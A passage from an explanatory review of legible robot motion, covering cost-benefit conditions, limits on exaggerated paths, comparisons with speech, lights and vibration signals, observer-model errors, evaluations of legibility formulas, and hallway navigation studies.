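Here t is the time until the person knows the goal, and u is the share of the head start that they actually use. The chance of a wrong start is p, and w is the time it takes to undo one. If a second of the person's time is worth v and a second of the robot's time is worth r, the legible movement pays off when

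v × S > r × Δ

The following numbers are illustrative. A direct reach takes 5 seconds and a legible one 5.35, so Δ is 0.35 seconds. The person recognizes the cup after 3 seconds when the reach is direct and after 2 when it is legible, but saves only half of that one-second difference because they look back to check. They start on the wrong ingredients in 10 percent of orders with direct motion and 4 percent with legible motion, and each mistake adds 5 seconds. Then S = 0.5 × 1 + 0.06 × 5 = 0.8 seconds.

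If both partners' time is worth the same, the pair gains 0.45 seconds per order. The gain disappears if the robot's time is worth more than about 2.3 times the person's, as it might be if one robot served several people.

Even when this condition holds, the order may not be ready sooner, because both partners have to finish first. If the robot's part takes R seconds and the person's part takes H, legible motion changes the finishing time from the larger of R and H to the larger of R + Δ and H − S.

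| Illustrative case | Robot's part, direct / legible | Person's part, direct / legible | Order ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person much slower | 10 s / 10.35 s | 12 s / 11.2 s | 0.8 s sooner |
| Person slightly slower | 10 s / 10.35 s | 10.5 s / 9.7 s | 0.15 s sooner |
| Robot slower | 12 s / 12.35 s | 10 s / 9.2 s | 0.35 s later |

Legible motion speeds up the order only if the person would otherwise finish more than Δ seconds after the robot. In Dragan and colleagues' tea-order experiment, people usually didn't finish that late, since the robot tended to be the slower partner. A person who finishes early gains some free time, but it is of little use if they can only wait for the cup.

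A robot can get most of the benefit of exaggerating its path from a modest swing, because the first bit of exaggeration adds the most confidence for the extra distance. In the earlier example with two goals, moving the waypoint from the direct line to 0.6 units right of the midline lengthens the path by about 0.1 percent for each percentage point of added confidence. Moving it from 0.6 to 1 adds about 0.6 percent per point, and moving it from 1 to 2 adds almost 6 percent per point.

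### Why the score alone leads to endless exaggeration

The legibility score contains only the probability of the true goal. The planner uses the cost function C to predict what the observer will infer, but it doesn't lower the score for longer paths.

Suppose the two goals are 1 unit to the left and right of the midline, the robot is heading for the right-hand one, and its hand is x units to the right with one unit of time left. If C is half the squared speed added up over the movement, the cheapest way to finish costs half the squared distance to the goal. The forward distance is the same for both goals and cancels, so the rival goal would cost this much more:

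[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x

With β = 1 and equal priors, the probability of the true goal is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), which is 88 percent at x = 1, 98 percent at x = 2 and 99.97 percent at x = 4. The probability never reaches 100 percent, so moving farther out always raises the score a little, while the cost of the detour grows roughly with the square of x. A planner that followed the score alone would keep moving the hand farther out even when the observer was already nearly certain of the goal.

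By then, a real observer might well think that the robot was malfunctioning or heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the planner search only where the formula is still plausible. Their trust region, first published in 2013, turns the problem into

maximize Legibility(path), subject to C(path) ≤ B

While the path's cost C is below B, the planner improves the path in the usual small steps. Once the cost reaches B, the planner removes the part of each step that would raise it and corrects any slight overshoot. The path can still change shape, for instance by swinging out earlier, but its cost can't rise above B. This has the same effect as subtracting a penalty λ × C from the score and recalculating λ at each step to keep the cost at B.

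The trust region doesn't make the observer model any more accurate. It also limits what the observer regards as effort, which may differ from the team's costs. A path can be well within the limit B and still take more time than it saves, so a designer needs to check both.

### Testing the limit on people

Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven limits on exaggeration to find out where it stops helping. The lowest allowed only the predictable path, and the others were 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 in the units of their cost function. The researchers recruited 320 people online and kept the data from 297. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving toward one of two goals and stopped it as soon as they knew which.

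The limit accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in scores. In the earlier comparison of legible and predictable paths, the type of path accounted for only 2 percent. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and the average score peaked at a limit of 40.

Dragan and Srinivasa expected the score to fall at very high limits, but it did not fall significantly. This may be because, judging by the individual answers, people tended to stop the video either almost at once, when the dot set off sharply to one side, or only when the dot was close to the goal. A measure based on when people stop the video could miss confusion between those two points.

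In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a movement with the lowest limit, a limit of 40 or a limit of 320. They guessed the goal and rated their confidence, and the researchers counted confidence in a wrong guess against the path. Confidence was higher at 40 than at either extreme. The paper gives p = 0.45 for the comparison between 40 and 320, which would not be significant, but this is probably a misprint for 0.045, which fits the reported test statistic. People who saw the 320 path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

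These results support having a limit, but engineers can't copy the value of 40, because it depends on the units of C and comes from a single scene with a dot. Each limit tested was double the previous one, so the best value could be anywhere between 20 and 80. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that a human arm would need a lower limit. They suggest learning the limit B from each user or setting it according to how ambiguous the direct path is.

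Too much exaggeration can also bother people even when they understand it. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants found the most legible setting overly assertive, and people who had to predict the 2-predictable robot too early found its odd first stops frustrating.

### When a direct movement is enough

Legible motion is not worth even a small Δ if it saves the person nothing. This happens when the cups are far apart, when the person has just asked for a particular one, or when the robot always fetches the cups in an order the person has learned.

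When a person and a robot have separate roles, the person may not need to know the robot's goal. Someone washing dishes at the far end of the room while the robot puts cups away can work without knowing which cup it will pick up. They may still want to know that the arm won't swing into them, but showing them which shelf it is heading for doesn't tell them that.

On a crowded table, the person would benefit from knowing the goal, but a longer path may cost time without making it much clearer.

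A planner can take some of this into account. According to Yammanuru and colleagues, a method by Bastarache and others for robots that pass people in hallways gives more weight to legibility when the situation is ambiguous and to efficiency otherwise. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* suggests putting efficiency first in time-critical tasks. But these planners would also have to determine whether the person needs the information, which they can't do from the positions of the cups alone.

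### Movement compared with words, lights and vibration

A robot could simply say "green cup". *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared spoken phrases, text, lights and body movement on the four-legged robot Spot. In the study, 210 people watched short videos in which Spot was about to turn, pass someone, start moving or deal with a pedestrian at a crossing. Within each scenario, Spot's route stayed the same and only the signal changed. The body signals included leaning toward a turn, stretching forward to show that it would go ahead, and crouching to give way.

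Without any signal, people correctly predicted the robot's next action about 14 percent of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among the six possible answers. Body movement raised this to 44 percent, lights to 58, speech to 82 and text to 88. Adding a second, matching signal to the explicit signals did not make people's predictions any more accurate. People were slightly less confident with body movement than with no signal (4.2 versus 4.7 out of 7), even though they predicted correctly far more often.

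Words clearly worked better than Spot's postures, but they were not tested against legible motion as Dragan and Srinivasa define it. The postures did not come from a planner that predicted what people would infer, and Spot never curved its path to rule out another goal. Videos also favor text and speech, because viewers have nothing else to look at and no background noise.

Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, tested in person how a robot could communicate through its movement and an explicit signal. Twelve people walked across a room while a small wheeled robot crossed their path at a right angle. In each trial, the robot was set either to let the person go first or to go first itself. In one condition, it only avoided collisions. In another, it planned its speed and direction using a model of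 how the person would interpret them and respond. In a third, it could also send vibrations to a device the person wore, with three short pulses for "you go first" and one long one for "I go first".

| Condition | Person passed in front when the robot meant to yield | Person passed in front when it did not | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 33% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Planned movement | 72% | 50% | 4.6 |
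| Planned movement and vibration | 94% | 11% | 6.6 |

Movement conveyed that the robot would yield much better than it conveyed that the robot would go first. A robot that slows down early seems to be giving way, but one that keeps going could just as easily have failed to notice the person. When the robot meant to yield, people walked an average of 6.79 meters with collision avoidance, 6.62 with planned movement, and 6.42 with planned movement and vibration. The last two distances did not differ significantly, so the clearer signal from adding vibration may not have shortened people's walks.

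The vibration had an advantage in this experiment. The researchers taught people the two vibration patterns beforehand and checked that everyone could tell them apart, but people had to work out for themselves how the robot moved, over ten practice trials. Passers-by don't wear a vibrating device or know what its patterns mean. The robot's planned movement also wasn't optimized for legibility. The robot slowed down early because its planner predicted that people would then go first.

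Lights need no wearable device, but people still have to know what they mean. In the study by Schreiter and colleagues, 77 percent of people recognized an error from red lights, compared with 91 percent when the small humanoid on top of the robot gestured and spoke. For a turn, 33 percent understood the lights and 77 percent understood the humanoid. Most people have learned that red signals a problem, but yellow lights that imitate a car's indicator seem to lose much of their meaning away from a road. Recognition also fell more for the lights than for the humanoid between the online videos and the museum.

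The most useful signal may also depend on where the person is looking. *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces* (LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues, 2021) compared three movement signals with three light signals at a table that a person and a robot shared. The light nearest the workspace did best, but its lead was not statistically significant.

### Putting planned motion into words

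Speech can describe things that a robot's path can hardly show, such as how hard the robot will press. In *CoRI*, Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns a robot's planned movement into sentences for the people it feeds, shaves or washes. The system receives a camera image and the planned path, including speed and force, but no description of the task.

The program first divides the path wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact begins or ends, or the robot pauses for more than two seconds. It then draws each part onto the image, using colors to show speed and force. A vision-language model describes the drawing, and a second language model writes one sentence for the person, which may include an instruction such as to take a bite.

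The robot finishes its first sentence before it starts moving. It starts each later movement halfway through the sentence that describes it. After the first sentence, the robot never stops just to talk, so most of the speech adds nothing to Δ.

Sixteen people tried the system in feeding and in simulated washing and shaving. They felt they understood and could predict the robot better than when it was silent or used a fixed phrase such as "I'm moving towards your wrist". Another language model scored how well the system's sentences matched a correct description of the plan. They scored 0.95 out of 1 in all three tasks, while the fixed phrases scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

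These results measure how well people thought they understood. Wang and colleagues did not time anyone's guesses or compare speech with legible motion. The system needs a complete plan in advance, partly because the language models take time to answer. It would suit a robot that washes someone's arm along a planned path better than one that changes course whenever a coworker moves.

### The price of a signal

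Too many signals would distract or annoy people, even if signaling doesn't slow the robot down, so Che and colleagues' planner applies a fixed penalty to each one. In simulation, it used its vibration signal only when it was unclear who should go first, not when the person or the robot was obviously closer to the crossing point.

The break-even condition can include this price as k, the cost of the signal to everyone who notices it:

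v × S > r × Δ + k

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the tea robot says "green cup" while it reaches directly for the cup. The person knows the goal after 0.7 seconds instead of 3 and never starts on the wrong ingredients. If they still use only half of the head start, they save 1.15 + 0.5 = 1.65 seconds, and the robot loses no time. The legible reach saved a net 0.45 seconds, so speech is better if k is below 1.2 seconds. But if ten colleagues can hear the robot and each loses 0.2 seconds of concentration, k is 2 seconds, and the legible reach is better.

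Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos (2021), in *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?*, argue that sound works well for occasional, general messages but is harder to understand when it has to convey frequent details of a robot's motion. For those details, they used flashing lights and projected arrows that showed either the robot's goal or its path. An arrow makes no noise and can point at one cup among many, but it needs a projector and a surface that people can see.

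Signals also lose their force. Che and colleagues assume that a person's belief in a message about which of two intentions the robot has fades as

P(intention as signaled) = (A × exp(−t/M) + 1) / (A × exp(−t/M) + 2)

where t is the time since the signal, A sets its initial strength and M sets how slowly it fades. With A = 18 and M = 3 seconds, chosen here for illustration, the belief is 95 percent at first, 88 percent after 3 seconds and 65 percent after 9. Meanwhile, the robot's movement keeps supplying new evidence. In their simulations, a false signal convinced the modeled person at first, until the robot's slowing down gradually persuaded them otherwise.

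A planner can choose what a robot communicates along with how it moves. Yammanuru and colleagues describe one by Dadvar and others that searches for the best combination of signals and path, treating people as "noisy sensors" who may miss or misunderstand a signal. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, let a robot decide at each point whether to act or speak. In their study, telling people what to do was the most effective way to communicate and did not reduce their trust in the robot, but many people doubted the robot's explanations of its behavior.

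### Explaining a plan or changing it

When a person finds a plan strange because they lack some fact about the robot or its surroundings, the robot can explain the plan or switch to one that they expect. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) presents a planner that minimizes

length of the explanation + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is how much more a plan costs than the robot's own best plan, and α sets how much weight the planner gives it. If α is as large as the number of differences between the robot's model of the task and the person's, the planner keeps the robot's best plan and finds the shortest explanation that makes that plan look sensible to the person.

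*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) gives an example in which a robot has to get past a blocked corridor. Most actions cost 10, going through a door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50. When each message costs 1, the robot takes its own best route and explains it. In a similar example, Sreedharan and colleagues raise the cost of each piece of information to 50, and the robot takes the expected route through the rubble instead.

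Whether a robot should explain itself or act in a way people can read depends on how much effort each takes, and nobody has measured this for real listeners. The 2017 planner leaves out the mental effort of following an explanation or a strange plan. It also treats each plan separately, although a person can use one explanation many times. Once the block-building robot has said which blocks are heavy, it can build every later tower in the way that takes the least effort. If it instead acts as if all the blocks were light, it uses extra effort each time. After an explanation, though, the person has to remember which blocks are heavy, and anyone who joins the team later has to be told.

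## What if the robot is wrong about what people expect or can see?

A movement meant to be legible can mislead people if the planner's model of the observer is wrong. The planner then chooses a movement that would be clear to someone who knows, considers or sees something different from the person at the counter.

In the earlier example with two goals, the hand starts at (0, 0), the cups stand at (1, 4) and (−1, 4), C is path length, and β is 5. When the hand swings out to (1, 1), the planner calculates that the person is 95 percent sure the hand is reaching for the right-hand cup. That calculation holds only if the person judges effort as the planner does, considers the same two cups as the possible goals, and can see the swing.

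### A detour the person can't explain

Suppose the robot is fetching the left-hand cup, and a long hotplate lies in its way, from (−1.5, 1) to (0.6, 1). The robot's sensors show that the plate is on, so the arm has to go around it. The person thinks the plate is off. The shortest safe route to either cup passes the right-hand end of the plate. A planner that assumes the person knows the plate is on therefore predicts that the person will give each cup a 50 percent chance when the hand reaches that point. But the person sees no reason for a detour, so they are 87 percent sure that the robot is fetching the right-hand cup.

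Going around the left-hand end would make the route 6 percent longer, and the person would be 99 percent sure of the correct cup. To calculate that this is worthwhile, the planner needs one cost function that keeps the arm away from the heat and another that represents what the person thinks an efficient route would be.

### A goal missing from the list

Now suppose the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, and there is also a sugar bowl at (3, 4). The planner's candidate goals include only the two cups, but the person thinks the robot might be reaching for the sugar. When the hand swings out to (1, 1), it is almost on the direct line to the bowl, so the person is 79 percent sure of the sugar and only 20 percent sure of the right-hand cup. A direct reach would have been less misleading, because a quarter of the way along it the person would have been 49 percent sure of the right-hand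 cup.

Adding every object on the counter to the list causes a different problem. If the planner includes the sugar bowl but the person never considers it, the path stays almost straight to avoid suggesting the bowl. The person is then about 69 percent sure that the robot is reaching for the cup, when they could have been 95 percent sure. A camera that finds the objects still can't show which ones the person thinks the robot might fetch.

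### A swing the person can't see

The usual formula assumes the observer knows exactly where the hand is. Someone sitting directly to the robot's side, with their eyes at counter height, sees one cup behind the other. The swing to (1, 1) moves the hand toward or away from them. Without other clues to depth, it looks the same as a swing toward the other cup, so they are only 50 percent sure which cup the robot is reaching for, instead of 95 percent.

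*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) addressed this by calculating cost in the observer's flat view of the scene. The planner projects the path and the goals onto that view, as a camera would, and then applies the usual legibility formula to the projection. The farther of two bottles appears higher up when seen from the side and slightly above, so a robot reaching for it exaggerates its motion upward instead of sideways. The upward path has no higher cost, but it is less clear to someone who can see the hand's position in all three dimensions.

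The method can also account for parts of the path the observer can't see. While the hand is out of sight, its exact route can't affect their guess, so the planner exaggerates the motion where the hand is visible. The observer still knows how much time has passed, and the planner estimates where they would expect the hand to be by then. When the hand reappears, the modeled observer again judges it by its position alone.

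Nikolaidis and colleagues tested partly hidden paths using a 22-second video of a dot that passed behind a screen with a small window. They stopped the video after 6, 12 and 18 seconds and asked people to guess the goal and rate their confidence. In 94 responses, a path that showed the dot in the window was significantly more legible than one planned as if there were no screen. The difference was largest at 12 seconds and nearly gone at 18, when the dot was in full view again. This supports the assumption that people judge the goal by where the dot reappears.

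A second test, with 196 responses, compared paths seen from the side. The path planned for that view was more legible overall, but scores for both paths fell near the end, when the dot came down toward its goal. Several people thought it was changing goals, because they had taken upward movement to mean that the dot was going to the farther goal and so took downward movement to mean that it was coming back.

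The researchers then used a simulated seven-jointed arm and collected 189 responses for a side view and 89 for an angled view. People guessed the goal correctly 44 percent of the time when the planner accounted for their viewpoint and 20 percent of the time when it did not. The improvement is large, but both rates are below the 50 percent expected from random guessing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations. Nikolaidis and colleagues concluded that the arm's path may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggested moving the robot's head and torso as well.

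A robot that points at objects can also be wrong about what people can see. *Legible Robot Pointing* (Holladay, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) found that optimizing a pointing gesture never made it less clear, but how much it helped depended on where the observer stood.

### Staying in view across a restaurant

A robot waiter travels much farther than a robot arm reaches, so a customer may miss most of its path. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, planned a robot's route through a virtual restaurant to suit one customer's field of view. In their study, customers who could see only part of the room guessed the robot's destination table correctly for longer when the planner accounted for their field of view.

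Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, built a planner that can change the route while the robot is driving. It uses a camera to estimate where people are and which way the target person's head is turned, and it assumes that this person can see 120 degrees. The planner then minimizes

C(path) = C_task + λ_sim × C_sim + λ_fov × C_fov

C_task covers the usual concerns, such as distance to the goal and to obstacles. To calculate C_sim, the planner first finds a path to each person the robot might be serving. C_sim rises when the robot's direction matches the path to someone else and falls when it matches the path to the right person, counting only the parts in view. C_fov rises as the robot moves away from the center of the person's view. The two λ values set how much weight each term gets.

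The researchers showed 132 people videos of a simulated robot in a restaurant, filmed from the position of one of two customers. Each video had three parts, each covering a quarter of the route, and ended before the robot arrived. After each part, people said whether the robot was coming to them or to the other customer, or that they weren't sure. A combined score, which gave the most weight to the first part, was between 0.75 and 0.85 for the legible planner and between 0.5 and 0.6 for the ordinary one. People were right more often with the legible planner in the first two parts, but not in the third.

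Amirian and colleagues did not call the new paths highly legible because they scored below the 0.8 the team had hoped for. They also found that the planner can produce zigzags when making a path differ from the others, and nobody has a general rule for setting the λ values. They ran the system on a real Pepper robot in a laboratory but did not test whether people there understood the robot better.

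All these methods represent what the person could see, but not whether they notice it. According to *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, distraction also changes how much legible movement helps.

### More than one person watching

Taylor and colleagues found that customers inferred the robot's goal less well from a route designed for someone at another table. Each customer's view of the room mattered more than how close they sat to that person. A route planned for the middle of a group may therefore fail if a pillar blocks half the group's view.

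Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, instead plan for all the observers together. They calculate a movement's legibility from each person's point of view and take the average. The planner can therefore choose a movement that is unclear to one person if it is clear enough to the others. Suppose one path scores 0.95 for one person and 0.40 for another, and a second path scores 0.65 for both. The first path has the higher average, 0.675, although it leaves one person unsure of the robot's goal. If both people have to act on what they see, a planner could maximize the lowest score instead, and would then choose the second path.

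### How well do the formulas predict what people guess?

A planner may have the right goals and viewpoint and still use a formula that predicts people's guesses poorly. Researchers usually test a new formula by comparing its best path with the best path from one older formula. Comparing every pair of ten formulas this way would take 45 experiments. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, needed only two, because they tested all ten on the same movements, which none of the formulas had generated. The formulas came from six papers and included the one by Dragan and Srinivasa and the version of it that accounts for viewpoint.

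For the first experiment, the researchers designed eight movements of a real arm toward one of three colored objects. About 80 people watched each movement, 640 in all. They saw the first quarter of it, then the first half, the first three quarters and the whole, and after each clip they guessed which object the arm was heading for. The researchers treated the share of correct guesses as the clip's true legibility and checked how closely each formula's ranking of the 32 clips matched the ranking from people's guesses.

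The rank correlations were mostly around 0.5. One formula did much better, but only because it uses people's guesses to calculate its score. A formula by Bodden and others, which compares the direction in which the hand is moving with the direction of the goal, was the best overall of the rest. Wallkötter and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, and tuning them for this task might have improved the results.

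Some formulas had a negative correlation, meaning they tended to give lower scores to clips that people understood better. Wallkötter and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for long paths. A longer clip shows more of the movement, so people guess better, but the penalty lowers its score. A planner that compares complete paths to the same cup would not have quite this problem. Using clips of different lengths may also have made other formulas look better than they are, since any score that rises as the hand gets closer to its goal will partly match people's guesses.

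Most of the formulas correlated with each other at 0.5 or more in absolute value, so two formulas that ranked the clips in opposite orders also counted as similar. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula had low or medium correlations with most of the others, although it predicted people's guesses about as well as they did. Several of the newer formulas were designed to improve on it, which may be why they differ from it. A formula's agreement with other formulas is not evidence that it predicts people's guesses.

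The second experiment tested the effect of viewpoint. Each of 102 people watched the first half of two simulated movements from one of three angles, with four cubes as possible goals. The share of correct guesses changed with the angle, but most of the formulas gave a movement the same score from every side. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula incorrectly rated the straighter movement as more legible. With only two movements, the experiment tests little more than whether a formula that doesn't account for the angle ranks them correctly, so it is better evidence that viewpoint matters than that one formula is better than another.

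Researchers can't reliably judge legibility by eye either. Two of the eight movements in the first experiment came out of discussions with colleagues. One was especially clear, but people initially misread the other, along with a movement the researchers had made confusing on purpose.

### Learning the observer model from people's guesses

If formulas written by hand predict people's guesses only moderately well, a program could learn the observer model from the guesses instead, using the method presented in *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022). For each possible goal, a neural network receives the position of the robot's hand relative to that goal and calculates how strongly the position suggests it. The program adds up these values along the path and turns the totals for all the goals into probabilities. During training, it adjusts the network until the probabilities match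 how often people chose each goal.

Because the network processes one goal at a time, it works in scenes with a different number of objects. But it receives no information about obstacles, and the total doesn't depend on the order of the hand's positions, so a movement toward a cup and the same movement in reverse would get the same score.

The researchers have not yet trained the network on people's guesses. They generated 100,000 random movements in 250 simulated scenes and labeled them with four existing formulas. In scenes with numbers of objects that had not appeared in training, the network matched the formula it had learned from in 89 to nearly 100 percent of cases. The method can evidently learn very different observer models, but the test does not show whether it can learn a better one, because a network that perfectly copies a moderately accurate formula predicts people no better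 than the formula does.

The learning method also needed about 10,000 labeled movements to reach 80 percent accuracy, and the rival method in the study needed about ten times as many. If 80 people judged each movement, as in the comparison of the ten formulas, labeling 10,000 movements would take 800,000 judgments.

A person could instead guide the robot's arm to show how they expect it to move. Dragan explains that a robot with only a few joints can work out a full cost function from such demonstrations, but the calculation becomes impractical for a whole arm. She instead has the robot learn how a demonstrated movement should change shape when the start or goal changes. In simulation, using more than eight noisy demonstrations brought little further improvement. Eight is far fewer than 10,000, but the demonstrations apply to one kind of movement, and inexperienced people find it hard to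 guide a robot's arm well.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

A robot could also describe its plan to a language model and ask how a person would interpret it. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with the late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They wrote 20 short situations, covering explicable, legible, predictable and deliberately ambiguous behavior in five settings. In one, a robot picks up a block that it has to take to a place on its left or right, then takes one step left. The models had to judge whether an observer would find this legible.

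The researchers asked 100 people the same questions, with 20 people per setting. Most people answered correctly, except in a harder setting about cargo at a port. GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly from people's, although a comparison based on 20 situations could miss sizable differences.

Small changes to the descriptions then caused errors. When Verma and colleagues added an irrelevant detail, GPT-4 got fewer answers right for all four kinds of behavior. When they added that the observer could not see the robot, the correct answer became "can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 situations. Of 20 people who watched a video in which the robot was blurred beyond recognition, 75 percent chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images reported that it couldn't see the robot in the blurred video but still got the question wrong.

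GPT-4 also changed its answers when the researchers asked the same question ten times. This is weaker evidence, because they had set the model to its most random mode.

Much more capable models have replaced the ones in the test, so a failure in 2023 doesn't show how a 2026 model would answer. But even a model that reasons without mistakes could be bad at predicting what people will think. In the hotplate example, the model might work out that the robot is avoiding the heat, while the person at the counter thinks the robot wants the other cup. The planner needs a prediction of that mistake, so tests of a new model have to compare its answers with people's guesses as well as with the correct answers.

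### Teaching people how the robot moves

The robot could let the person learn how it moves instead of correcting its model of the person. Dragan and Srinivasa tested how well people can learn to predict a robot's motion this way in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014). They recruited 25 people online, only five of whom had a technical background, and asked them to learn how HERB reaches for a bottle. The participants watched 13 reaches to different places on a table, from the simplest to the most complex.

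Before and after this training, participants took a test with six situations. In each one, they saw the robot at its starting position and described how they expected its arm to move. Then they watched three clearly different reaches and picked the one that matched their expectation, or none. Nobody told them which answers were right. They chose the robot's actual movement 62 percent of the time before the training and 77 percent afterwards.

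Participants improved in situations from the training and in variations of them, such as one with a new obstacle. They did not improve when the bottle stood in an unfamiliar place at the edge of the area covered by the training. Yet they rated their confidence in predicting the robot's movements at 5.76 out of 7.

Dragan and Srinivasa then made the arm move less naturally by having the planner move the shoulder more so that the wrist moved less, the opposite of what people do when they reach. A new group of 24 people chose the correct movement 34 percent of the time before training, about the same as chance, and 48 percent of the time afterwards. When the more natural reach was among the choices, slightly more people picked it than picked the movement they had just been trained on.

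More practice did not help in a follow-up, where groups of 25 people watched 13, 21 or 29 examples of the less natural motion. Accuracy was no higher with 21 examples than with 13, and it was lower with 29, even for situations people had seen in training. The researchers suggest that people with many examples may look for a general rule and lose track of particular cases, but say the drop could be due to chance.

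People might learn more from a different kind of training. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) notes that this study relied partly on repetition, and argues that people also need contrast, such as examples of how the robot does not move.

Training can also make people too confident. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while feeling sure that its arm would not hit them. Before the training, they stood about 84 centimeters away on average, although the arm could reach 114 centimeters. Afterwards, they stood about 19 centimeters closer. This was close to the safe distance, on average, for the reach they were about to see, but half of them stood too close. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer, because people keep their distance from it.

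Watching the robot improved people's predictions, so having a model of it helps, at least for predicting its path. But most of what helped them was knowledge they already had. Before training, people were right 28 percentage points more often about the natural motion than about the less natural one. Training added only about 15 points for each motion, so people trained on the less natural motion still did worse than untrained people did with the natural one. The comparison is rough, because the people who saw the less natural motion also had to choose between more confusing alternatives. Still, it suggests that designers gain more by fitting a robot's movements to what people already expect than by teaching people to expect something else.

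## Does it still work when the person is moving, adapting or distracted?

The person at the tea counter stands still while working out which cup the robot is reaching for. In a hallway, the person and the robot both move and change course in response to each other, and the person may be looking at a phone. The usual legibility formula assumes an attentive observer who stays out of the robot's way, so its success at the counter is weak evidence that it would work in hallways and streets.

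### The goal a pedestrian needs to infer

When a robot comes toward you down a hallway, you can tell that it is heading for the end behind you, but you also need to know which side it will pass on. If you both step to the same side, you block each other, and the same thing may happen on the next step. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the "reciprocal dance". The robot fails to predict the person's movement and surprises them, and the person then reacts unpredictably.

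Making the robot's destination legible doesn't help a person in a hallway tell which side it will pass on. An efficient path to one end of the hallway already rules out the other end, so the most predictable path is also the most legible one. That path runs straight down the middle, where it gives the person the least evidence about the passing side. *Social Momentum* (2018) pointed out that earlier methods focused on the robot's final position because their designers had static or structured surroundings in mind. *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith, 2023) generalized the definitions of legibility and predictability to moving goals, so that a passing side can count as a goal.

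In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis compared five controllers, the programs that steer the robot while it drives.

| Controller | What the robot tries to make clear | How it chooses this |
|---|---|---|
| No legibility | Nothing | – |
| Destination | The end of the hallway it is going to | Fixed by the task |
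| Fixed side | The side on which it will pass | At random, beforehand |
| Adaptive side | The side on which it will pass | Takes the side the person seems less likely to take |
| Social Momentum | The side on which it will pass | Reinforces the side on which the two are already starting to pass |

All five controllers use the same kind of planner. Twenty times a second, it compares 250 possible movements over the next 3 seconds and starts on the best one. It assumes the person will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The controllers differ only in what they add to the usual penalties for collisions and delay.

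For the fixed and adaptive sides, the planner places imaginary goals to the left and right of the hallway's end. It treats them like two cups and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which one the person would infer. The adaptive controller also applies the rule to the person's path to estimate which side they are heading for.

Social Momentum uses angular momentum, a measure of how strongly moving bodies turn around a point, instead of imaginary goals. If a person and a robot approach each other along parallel lines, their angular momentum is proportional to the distance between the lines multiplied by their closing speed. Its sign gives the side on which they will pass, and it is zero if they are heading straight for each other. The planner favors movements that increase its size without changing its sign, so a slight shift to one side soon becomes a clear one.

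### Forty-five people in a narrow hallway

For their first study, Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 meters wide and 5.8 meters long out of room dividers. They asked 45 people recruited at a university to imagine they were factory inspectors. Each participant walked back and forth to put colored stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot approached them head-on each time. Everyone did one trial with each controller, in varying order.

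To measure how early the person and the robot settled how they would pass each other, the researchers calculated at each moment how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They then found the point from which the predicted distance between their centers stayed at 0.8 meters or more. Conflict-resolution time runs from that point until the person and the robot are actually closest, so a longer time means that they settled this earlier.

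| Controller | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence, out of 9 | Discomfort, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People walked at about 1.1 meters per second and the robot drove at up to 0.33. At those speeds, they were still a little over 2 meters apart when they settled which side to pass on with Social Momentum, but only about 10 centimeters apart with destination legibility. Destination legibility did no better than no legibility at all, and the robot did significantly less of the avoiding. Participants complained that the robot "ignored my location" and made them feel they were about to bump into it.

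People also changed speed less abruptly when the robot showed a passing side by any of the three methods than when it showed its destination or showed nothing. The amount they turned as they walked did not differ significantly.

After each trial, participants rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", and their ratings did not differ significantly between controllers either. The wording may partly explain this. It suits a robot reaching for one of several cups, but in a hallway anyone can tell where the robot is going, whichever side it takes.

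Goyal and colleagues introduced conflict-resolution time after the ratings had shown no difference, so they present this part of the analysis as exploratory. The controllers ranked in the same order for required distances from 0.6 to 1 meter. However, the measure only records when there was enough room. A robot can make room by itself, so the measure doesn't show when the person understood why there was enough.

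### When the person is doing something else

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention as a lower rationality coefficient β, so a distracted person draws weaker conclusions from the same movement.

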